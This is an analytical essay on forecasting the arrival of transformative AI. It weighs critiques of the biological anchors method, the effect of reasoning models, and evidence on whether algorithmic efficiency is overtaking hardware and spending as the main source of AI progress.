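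A forecaster can include breakthroughs without knowing when they will happen, because a breakthrough moves the forecast date by the same amount whenever it comes, as long as it comes before the gap closes. Suppose that ordinary progress halves the compute needed every four years, that hardware adds 0.4 doublings a year, and that each breakthrough cuts the compute needed by a factor of 100. The gap of 26.6 doublings in the earlier worked example then takes 41 years to close with no breakthroughs, 31 years with one and 20 years with two. But the forecaster still has to guess how many breakthroughs there will be and how large, and in this example each one moves the date by about a decade.

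In a passage quoted in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra considers the chance of a breakthrough that makes an impossible training run feasible, separately from steady progress. Her six anchors have a combined weight of 90%. According to a comment on *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, the other 10% is her probability that basically no amount of compute would be enough with the ideas of 2020.

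That 10% covers the risk that deep learning never works. Yudkowsky was more concerned that it might work eventually but that researchers would first find a method that needs less computing power.

### An upper bound

In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky responds to this objection by using the forecast to estimate roughly how late transformative AI could come, without claiming to know how it will be developed. He says he agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard of the method but still finds it very useful.

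His *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* quotes Cotra's version of this argument, which is that by the time somebody can afford to build transformative AI by brute force, somebody will plausibly have built it that way or by a cheaper route. On this view, a better paradigm can only bring the date forward. Cotra expected her model to overestimate the probability for a near date such as 2025, because data, testing or regulation might cause delays even if the compute was affordable. She expected it to underestimate the probability for a date like 2075, because researchers would probably have found an entirely different path by then.

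This is a good defence of the method, but it only partly defends the forecast of 2050, because Cotra treated that date as a rough central estimate rather than an upper bound. She did so after weighing what she called "a large cloud of heterogeneous considerations", some of which she thought made her estimates too late and others too early. A paradigm that needed less computing power could make a central estimate wrong even if it left an upper bound intact.

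The same argument causes trouble for Yudkowsky, who wanted to claim both that Cotra's estimate was almost worthless and that it was predictably too late. His imaginary Open Philanthropy objects that he can't claim both. If the methods that produce AGI need more compute than Cotra allowed for, her date could be too early. Alexander points out that Moravec and other earlier forecasters had erred in that direction.

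Yudkowsky admits "there's some justice to that" and separates the two claims. The first is that we can learn very little from biological estimates, and the second is that, on his own model, Cotra's dates happen to be too late. The second doesn't follow from the first, and he gives no date of his own that anyone could check.

They also disagreed about how soon a new paradigm was likely. Karnofsky thought it was "off" to confidently expect one to be dominant by 2040, because deep learning had produced most AI breakthroughs for nearly a decade and neural networks had been a contender for most of the field's history. He added that researchers may have changed approach more often before 2012 because they were making less progress. Yudkowsky had already argued that three decades is plenty of time for big changes in an intensively researched field, especially since researchers have strong economic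 reasons to look for something cheaper. On the evidence available in 2021, Karnofsky's view seems stronger for the following ten years than for the following thirty.

### Can new paradigms keep a trend smooth?

Kurzweil drew the opposite lesson from the history of technology, that changes of paradigm keep computation getting cheaper. In his account, the integrated circuit is the fifth technology in this long trend, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors. Each technology improved until it approached its limits, and then engineers developed the next. If he is right, a forecaster can extend the trend without knowing what comes next.

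Carl Shulman took a similar view of AI methods, which Alexander summarizes as "once the compute is ready, the paradigm will appear". This was one of the two ideas that influenced Alexander most in 2022. The other was that natural and artificial devices usually differ in efficiency by only a few factors of ten. He also found Yudkowsky's argument about paradigms persuasive, but thought it mostly added uncertainty to the forecast. He joked about Cotra's report, "I do not make an update of literally zero upon reading it".

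Kurzweil's argument works better for computers than for AI. One can count calculations per second on a machine made of relays or of transistors, so the measure keeps its meaning when the technology changes. A forecaster of human-level AI needs to know how much compute it requires, which nobody can observe until somebody builds the system.

Researchers can graph other things, and some of those graphs have been smooth. Yudkowsky warned against being impressed by this. He predicted that someone in 2040 would say everything since 2020 had followed a trend, but that nobody in 2020 could tell which trend that person would choose.

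### Did the GPT models stall?

In 2021 Yudkowsky also doubted that the brute-force route would work. He mostly suspected that scaling "the exact GPT architecture" up to Cotra's human-sized network and training it with existing techniques would produce a system that stopped improving not far beyond GPT-3. He guessed that it might perform like GPT-4, which did not exist yet, but not much better. If he was right, Cotra's calculation would not even give an upper bound.

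Later models are much better than GPT-4. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that GPT-4 could complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person about three and a half minutes, while GPT-5 could complete half of those that take 214 minutes, about sixty times as long. METR later corrected its results for recent models, lowering them by up to 20%. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the best systems were close to handling tasks that take a day by February 2026.

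But nobody has run the experiment Yudkowsky described. Cotra's brain-sized network would have about ten thousand times as many parameters as GPT-3, and developers have since changed both the architecture and the training.

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is a closer test. It relied mainly on a larger training run of the older kind, with no special training in step-by-step reasoning. It improved on OpenAI's earlier models of the same type but did much worse than smaller reasoning models on competition mathematics. Larger training runs of this kind still brought gains, but they were no longer the quickest way to improve at mathematics.

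Yudkowsky's literal guess therefore remains untested, but the conclusion he drew from it looks weaker than it did in 2021. Karnofsky thought that something "not too far off" the GPT architecture, with decades of further innovation, was a strong contender to produce transformative AI. Today's models fit that description fairly well, although they have not reached human level and progress could still stall before they do.

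Yudkowsky's own example of a possible innovation was the mixture of experts, which he said he didn't expect to go anywhere. Developers now use it in many of their largest models. He counted it as a development within deep learning, and a forecaster can include it in the formula as an efficiency gain, so it does not make the formula meaningless.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that no paradigm shift of the kind Yudkowsky predicted had happened by February 2026. Alexander still credits him with a broader argument that Cotra's date was too late. Either deep learning would succeed soon, or it would take until the 2050s and researchers would probably find something better in the meantime. Alexander thinks the first happened.

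This reasoning leaves out a third possibility, that deep learning stalls and researchers need decades to find a replacement. It also assumes that deep learning is about to reach human level. Alexander's evidence for that is rapid progress and what forecasters now expect, and either could be misleading.

### Is training models to reason a new paradigm?

Reasoning models are the strongest candidate for a change of paradigm since 2021. A developer starts with an ordinary language model and gives it many problems whose answers a computer can check, such as problems in mathematics and programming. The model writes out its working, and a training method called reinforcement learning strengthens the habits that lead to correct answers. The trained model works through new problems in the same way before it answers, and it usually does better if it can write for longer. OpenAI released the first widely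 known model of this kind, o1, in 2024.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a "kink" that year in the length of tasks AI could complete, and links it to the use of more compute while answering. Alexander doesn't consider this a new paradigm, because it was small compared with the twelve orders of magnitude the forecast covers and affected something Cotra wasn't measuring.

That last reason could equally be used against Cotra, who, like Moravec, left out a use of compute that later became important. Moravec left out training. Yudkowsky defends him by pointing out that in 1988 a programmer just wrote a chess program and ran it. Moravec couldn't have known that developers would later use millions of times as much compute to train a system as to run it. Cotra included training, but developers then found that they could get better results by using more compute to run the system.

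The two omissions differ greatly in size. Yudkowsky estimated that Cotra's training requirement was about ten trillion times the computation Moravec had in mind. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning training improved results on some science and mathematics tests by as much as about a tenfold increase in training compute would have.

A tenfold gain is 3.3 doublings. At the rate Cotra assumed for algorithms, such a gain would take about eight years, so it would have been a large departure from her model's forecast. At a threefold yearly gain, it would take about two years, so it looks like a large but ordinary improvement. In the earlier worked example, it would bring the date forward by about four years.

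The figure of ten probably makes reasoning look too much like a pure efficiency gain. Such a gain reduces the compute needed for the same result, but a reasoning model uses more compute every time it answers. For a model that answers billions of questions, this extra compute could exceed the amount saved in training. The estimate also covers early models and subjects where answers are easy to check. Later models may have gained more from this training, and it may help less with work that can't be graded automatically.

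It is also unclear whether ten times more ordinary training would have produced the same abilities. This is the same question as in Yudkowsky's test of 2006 methods, on a smaller scale. GPT-4.5's weak mathematics results suggest that the answer depends on the subject. If the gains from ordinary training level off on some kinds of problem, matching those abilities could take much more than ten times the compute, or no amount might be enough.

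Reasoning training also needed the right data and tasks, which a forecast based on compute leaves out. In a comment on *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, a reader familiar with language research had argued that these could be a bigger obstacle than compute. The reader thought GPT-3 was a lucky case, because predicting the next word lets a model learn from any text, and doubted that anyone knew what data AGI would need.

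Another commenter thought companies could solve this problem with money. A company that spends $10 billion on a training run could spend a tenth as much to pay 2,000 professionals $100,000 a year each for five years to build better training tasks. Checkable problems in mathematics and programming turned out to be useful for training, which supports both commenters to some extent. Developers did need a new kind of task, and once they had the idea they could produce large numbers of problems.

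Yudkowsky wrote that even a small shift within deep learning would spoil Cotra's calculation if it cut the computing needed by more than half over two years. Reasoning training meets that standard on the tests where it gave a tenfold gain. But so does the threefold yearly gain that researchers measured in language models before reasoning training existed, so the standard can't be used to distinguish a new paradigm from fast ordinary progress.

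Reasoning training is partly a new paradigm by the definition at the start of this section, because it changes where developers use compute and what they get for it. But it still uses Transformers and gradient descent, and starts from a model trained to predict text. For a forecast, the size of the gain matters more than whether the method counts as a new paradigm. Forecasters have now seen the gain, so they can add it to their formula as roughly tenfold. In 2020 they would have had to guess both that it would come within four years and that it would be tenfold, when it could as easily have been twofold or a thousandfold.

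## Is software supplying a growing share of AI progress?

If software supplies a growing share of AI progress, forecasts that extend Moore's law will get worse over time, because they track only hardware, which accounts for a shrinking share. To test whether software's share is growing, we first need a measure of progress. The most convenient is growth in effective compute, which combines physical training compute with algorithmic efficiency.

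Software's share also depends on whether we compare it with Moore's law alone or with all growth in training compute, most of which comes from larger budgets. According to most of the recent estimates, software improves much faster than the price of computation falls, and about as fast as total training compute grows. But showing that software's share is growing requires estimates for at least two periods.

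### Room at the top

*There's plenty of room at the Top* (Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues, 2020) makes the general case that software will matter more. For fifty years computers had become faster largely because engineers made transistors smaller, but silicon transistors cannot get much smaller than they are today. Leiserson and colleagues therefore expected future gains to come increasingly from the "Top" of the computing stack (software, algorithms and hardware design) and less from the "Bottom" (semiconductor physics and chip manufacturing).

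One of their examples, reported in Mytton's *Paper notes*, is a program that multiplies two matrices (tables of numbers). Rewriting a four-line version from Python, a language that is easy to write but slow to run, into C makes it 47 times faster. If the programmer also splits the work into parallel parts and uses features specific to Intel's processors, it runs 62,806 times faster than the Python version. At that ratio, a seven-hour job would finish in less than half a second on the same machine.

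AI developers already have most of this speedup for matrix multiplication, which takes up most of a neural network's computing time. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, supplies highly tuned software for it, and researchers' Python code usually calls that software. The fast program also does about as many multiplications as the slow one, so its speed, like FlashAttention's, wouldn't count as algorithmic progress in a comparison of the number of operations.

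Leiserson and colleagues expected gains from the Top to be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic", with diminishing returns. The history of algorithms supports this. Ho and colleagues report that in Sherry and Thompson's survey, only 30% to 43% of algorithm families improved faster than hardware on moderately sized problems. AI could be one of the fields where algorithms improve faster than hardware, partly because a company that spends heavily on one training run has a strong reason to look for savings.

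### Are AI chips improving more slowly?

Improvement in the chips used for AI has not slowed so far. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers the specifications of 102 Nvidia chips from 2007 to 2025. Among the fastest chips of each year, peak speed on 16-bit numbers, a format widely used in AI, rose by 68.7% a year. Moore's law, with a doubling every two years, would give 41%. The speed of Intel's desktop processors grew only a little faster than 68.7% a year in the late 1990s.

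A good part of this growth came from new designs. Nvidia added special hardware for 16-bit numbers in 2016 and Tensor Cores, which multiply small matrices, in 2017. Together these changes made the chips roughly ten times faster at such work. A tenfold jump over eighteen years equals about 14% a year, so without it the growth rate would have been about 48%, not far above Moore's law.

Nvidia also cut back on features that AI doesn't need. The peak speed of its best chips on 64-bit numbers, which many scientific simulations require, has fallen since 2022. Chipmakers can't repeat such gains indefinitely. The newest chips can already calculate with 4-bit numbers, and Del Sozzo and colleagues think it's implausible that the numbers will keep getting shorter.

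Tensor Cores are an advance in hardware design, which Leiserson's scheme places in the Top, so Nvidia's record supports the 2020 prediction. But anyone who divides AI progress between hardware and algorithms would count them as hardware, so the prediction can come true without software gaining any share.

Price matters as much as speed to a forecaster. The launch price of the fastest chips rose by 22.7% a year, so their speed per dollar rose by about 37% a year. Memory bandwidth per dollar, the rate at which a chip can move data to and from its memory for a given price, rose by less than 6% a year, so better chips have done little to cut the cost of tasks limited mainly by memory bandwidth.

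Epoch AI estimated price-performance from sales of 24 kinds of AI chip, weighting each chip by how much buyers spent on it. Between 2023 and 2025, the peak performance that an average dollar bought rose by 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, and then performance per dollar roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

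The average over a longer period is about the same. Adjusted for inflation, Nvidia's GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, but has about 200 times the performance. That makes it 37 times as cost-effective, a gain of about 49% a year over nine years.

Earlier estimates were lower. In an older study, Epoch AI listed an estimate that performance per dollar doubled every 4.4 years, a gain of 17% a year. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found that even raw speed grew only 36% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues think studies with such low rates give too much weight to chips that few people use and wrongly separate Tensor Cores from other ways of doing the same calculation.

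All these figures use the peak speeds in chip specifications, which real training runs don't reach. Epoch AI also prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay their manufacturers, which is less than an outside buyer would pay.

### A yearly account

Suppose that training compute grows fivefold a year and that better algorithms make each operation worth three times as much. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year. Because the two factors multiply, their logarithms add, and each factor's share is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of the total:

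*share of algorithms* = ln 3 / ln 15 = 1.10 / 2.71 ≈ 41%

If a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computation each year, cheaper computation supplies ln 1.3 / ln 15, or about 10%, of the progress. The remaining 50% comes from growth in training compute beyond what falling prices provide, mostly due to larger budgets.

The table repeats the calculation with other rates, including Epoch AI's newer figure for price-performance, the sixfold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2025 for the most capable models, and the tenfold best guess from Epoch AI's 2026 review. Training compute grows fivefold in every row. Some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding.

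| Computation per dollar | Algorithmic efficiency | Share from cheaper computation | Share from other growth in compute | Share from algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 3 times | 10% | 50% | 41% |
| 1.3 times | 6 times | 8% | 40% | 53% |
| 1.49 times | 3 times | 15% | 45% | 41% |
| 1.49 times | 6 times | 12% | 36% | 53% |
| 1.49 times | 10 times | 10% | 31% | 59% |

In every row of the table, algorithms contribute at least 2.7 times as much growth as cheaper computation, so a forecaster who uses only Moore's law leaves out most of the growth. Algorithms contribute more than all growth in training compute only if algorithmic efficiency grows more than fivefold a year. This is uncertain, because the review's 80% interval runs from twofold to fiftyfold, which would put algorithms' share anywhere from 30% to 71%.

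The growth rate of training compute is also uncertain. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite estimates that the computing demand of large AI models doubles every six to ten months, which means it grows between 2.3-fold and fourfold a year. At 2.3-fold, even a threefold gain from algorithms would be 57% of the total.

The column for other growth in compute includes some software improvements. If engineers write better code that keeps the chips busy for more of the day, the same budget pays for a larger training run, even though the price of chips hasn't changed. Leiserson and colleagues recommended this kind of work, but in the table it looks the same as extra spending.

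Some of the progress credited to algorithms also comes from spending, because that category includes gains from better data. When a company pays mathematicians to write training problems and its models improve, the improvement counts as algorithmic.

The account also assumes that a better algorithm helps a small training run as much as a large one, which is often false. It leaves out the computation a model uses when it answers questions.

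### The price of an answer

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) did a similar calculation for the cost of using models. They collected old prices from archived web pages and calculated what it cost to run each model through three tests between April 2024 and November 2025. Their main results cover models that had a better score or a lower price than any earlier competitor.

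The price of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and 11.7-fold a year on competition mathematics. For open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, it fell 4.6-fold and 4.7-fold respectively. Because many companies can sell access to the same open model, none can charge much more than the cost of running it. *The Price of Progress* therefore attributes the difference to competition, which forces developers to accept lower profits.

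Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues then removed the effect of cheaper hardware, which left a gain of about threefold a year from algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about 70% of the fall in price on the science questions and 48% on mathematics, and hardware accounts for 21% and 15%. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives the same figure and interval for science questions, so the two papers shouldn't count as independent evidence.

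The paper makes a small error in adjusting for hardware. It cites a study that found performance per dollar improves by about 30% a year, but it divides by 1.43, which would be right if *costs* fell by 30% a year. Dividing by 1.3 would raise the gain from algorithms to about 3.5-fold. Using Epoch AI's newer figure of 1.49 would give about 3.1-fold, so the error makes little difference.

The choice of models makes a much larger difference. Across all open-weight models on the science questions, not just the best-value ones, the price fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than cheaper hardware alone should have lowered it. The paper attributes this to many developers trying to improve other things, such as speed or different abilities. That is plausible, but it means the threefold gain describes the best-value models, not models in general. On a third test, of software engineering, the data are so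 sparse that the price may not have fallen at all.

While the cost of reaching a given score fell, the cost of running the top-scoring model through these tests rose between threefold and 18-fold a year, because top models became larger and wrote longer answers. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model on a set of visual puzzles.

On the science questions, this extra spending may explain about half of the progress. *The Price of Progress* measures improvement on a scale that corrects for the limits of 0% and 100%. Among the best value models, scores rose by 1.30 units a year, but by only 0.68 when the price stayed the same. The difference was smaller for mathematics (2.6 and 2.2) and software engineering (1.1 and 0.89). So on some tasks, part of what looks like better software is more computation per answer. However, holding the price constant made no difference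 among the seven models that had set records on the science questions, though seven are probably too few to separate the effect of price from the effect of time.

### Has the share grown?

The clearest series over time comes from Ho and colleagues in their 2024 study, and in it the share of algorithms *fell*.

Ho and colleagues compare their 22,000-fold gain from algorithms with the growth in physical compute, which was about a millionfold between 2014 and 2023. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms supplied about 42% of the combined gain and physical compute 58%. They caution that their data do not directly show a saving as large as 22,000-fold.

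They also divided the credit for the fall in language models' prediction errors. To avoid choosing which change comes first, they averaged the results over every possible order, a method economists call Shapley values. The table compares a recurrent network from 2012 with later models, including Gopher, a language model DeepMind announced in 2021.

| Later model | Share from larger models and more text | Share from algorithms |
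|---|---|---|
| LSTM from 2016 | 59% | 41% |
| Transformer from 2018 | 67% | 33% |
| GPT-2 | 75% | 25% |
| GPT-3 | 81% | 19% |
| Gopher | 78% | 22% |

Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithms account for only 7% of the improvement between the 2018 Transformer and GPT-3. Across all their comparisons, algorithms account for 5% to 40% of the improvement, and compute for the other 60% to 95%. They point out that an earlier study of image recognition by Erdil and Besiroglu also found that compute had become more important over time.

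They found no sign that algorithmic progress had slowed after the invention of the Transformer. If anything, the rate rose slightly. Software's share more likely fell because developers began to spend far more on compute, especially after GPT-2.

This is decent evidence against a growing share up to about 2021, but the main equation assumes that algorithms improve at the same rate every year. The estimated share can therefore change only with how quickly models and data grew, so the method would probably miss a gradual acceleration in algorithms. It also leaves out post-training, which became much more important after 2021.

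Combining studies of later years makes algorithms' share of progress appear to triple, but such a series may be misleading. Hernandez and Brown's figures for 2012 to 2018 put the share at 20%, based on a 25-fold gain in efficiency. The 2024 study puts it at 42%, and Epoch AI's best guess of a tenfold yearly gain puts it at 59%.

Most of that rise probably comes from differences in method. The 25-fold gain is for recognizing images, while the tenfold gain is for language models and includes post-training. If we use the 2024 study's rate of 2.7-fold a year in both periods, algorithms' share rises only from 32% to 38%. That increase comes entirely from compute growth slowing from about eightfold a year before 2018 to the fivefold assumed here.

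Epoch AI's sales data give a more consistent comparison, though only for two years and only for hardware. Its quarterly figures add up to about $39 billion spent on AI chips in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, in 2025 dollars. The table combines these totals with the change in average performance per dollar and assumes a threefold gain from algorithms in both years.

| | 2023 to 2024 | 2024 to 2025 |
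|---|---|---|
| Spending on chips | 3.1 times | 1.6 times |
| Performance per dollar | 1.23 times | 1.91 times |
| Total performance bought | 3.8 times | 3.1 times |
| Share from spending | 46% | 22% |
| Share from cheaper computation | 8% | 29% |
| Share from algorithms, if threefold | 45% | 49% |

The share from cheaper computation more than tripled, while the share from algorithms hardly changed. The chip figures cover all AI chips sold rather than those in the largest training runs, and a company may use a chip for several years after buying it. Still, the comparison is evidence against a steady shift from hardware to software. Hardware's share can rise sharply when a much better generation of chips arrives.

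Some evidence suggests that algorithms have contributed a larger share of AI progress since 2023. GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4 and used at most about ten times as much training compute, according to *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors*. Training compute therefore grew at most 2.6-fold a year. If algorithms improved threefold a year over the same period, they supplied at least 54% of the growth in effective compute between the two models.

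Meanwhile, capabilities have improved faster. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* dashboard, as of December 2025, shows its index of model capabilities rising by 15.5 points a year since the start of 2024, which is faster than before. If models improve faster without a faster rise in training compute, something else must be contributing more. Better algorithms and reasoning training are candidates, but so are longer and more expensive answers. This seems to be the best argument that software's share is growing, but it rests on two models and an index that doesn't separate the causes.

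### What would raise the share?

Algorithms' share of AI progress can rise because algorithms improve faster or because compute grows more slowly. The table starts with fivefold growth in training compute, a threefold gain from algorithms and a 1.49-fold gain in computation per dollar, then changes one or two of these rates at a time.

| What changes | Yearly growth in effective compute | Share from algorithms |
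|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15-fold | 41% |
| Computation stops getting cheaper | 10-fold | 48% |
| Compute grows only because it gets cheaper | 4.5-fold | 73% |
| The same, and algorithms improve half as fast | 2.6-fold | 58% |
| Algorithms improve twice as fast | 45-fold | 58% |

Algorithms have the same share in the last two rows, but effective compute grows 2.6-fold a year in one and 45-fold a year in the other. Closing the 10⁸-fold gap from the earlier worked example would take about nineteen years at the slower rate and less than five at the faster one. A forecaster can therefore learn almost nothing about the date of human-level AI from the share alone.

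If computation stopped getting cheaper, the share of algorithms in the table would rise by only seven percentage points, because falling prices are a fairly small part of the total. This assumes that developers keep increasing their budgets as before. They might not, because each increase in training compute would then need a proportional increase in spending, and budgets would reach their limit sooner.

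A limit on spending would have a much larger effect. Spending cannot grow more than threefold a year forever, because it would eventually exceed what any company or country could afford. In Epoch AI's sales data, growth in spending on chips already slowed from 3.1-fold to 1.6-fold between 2024 and 2025. Cheaper computation made up for much of the difference that year, but buyers can't count on a new generation of chips to do so every year.

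If budgets stopped growing, algorithms' share of progress could reach 73%, but only if algorithms kept improving at the same rate. Some algorithmic gains have depended on larger training runs, and researchers need compute for experiments, so the row in which algorithms also slow down may be more realistic. Software's share would rise in that case too, even though software would be improving more slowly.

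### If AI systems do the research

AI systems that do algorithm research could raise software's share of AI progress by improving algorithms faster. If they doubled the rate of improvement, a threefold gain would take six months instead of a year. Algorithms would then improve ninefold a year, and their share would rise from 41% to 58%.

But the AI systems would need chips to run on. If we credit the extra progress to the compute that runs them, algorithms' share falls to 29%. Both ways of counting are defensible. Crediting the progress to algorithms is probably better for estimating how much could be done with existing chips. For predicting what would happen if the supply of new chips were cut, it matters more how much of the research depends on new chips.

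The evidence from 2026 is mixed. The share of OpenAI's research compute that its own models used for coding rose a hundredfold, which is a large change in how the company works. But this figure doesn't measure what the models discovered, and much of the work may have been routine programming that made no algorithm more efficient.

METR did measure results in its NanoGPT experiment, and the agents' progress soon levelled off. If that pattern held generally, automated research would bring a quick jump in efficiency, and the yearly rate of improvement would then fall back towards what people can achieve. Algorithms' share of AI progress would rise for a while and then drop. However, later agents may keep finding improvements for longer, especially on problems that fewer people have studied.

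The rising cost of experiments could also hold back automated research. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues point out that if tests of the best models take more time and money, it becomes harder to find out whether a change has helped. The same applies to reinforcement learning. AI agents could produce ideas much faster than people do, but a company would still need enough compute to test them. In that case, automated research would first raise demand for chips, and spending on compute could grow along with software progress.
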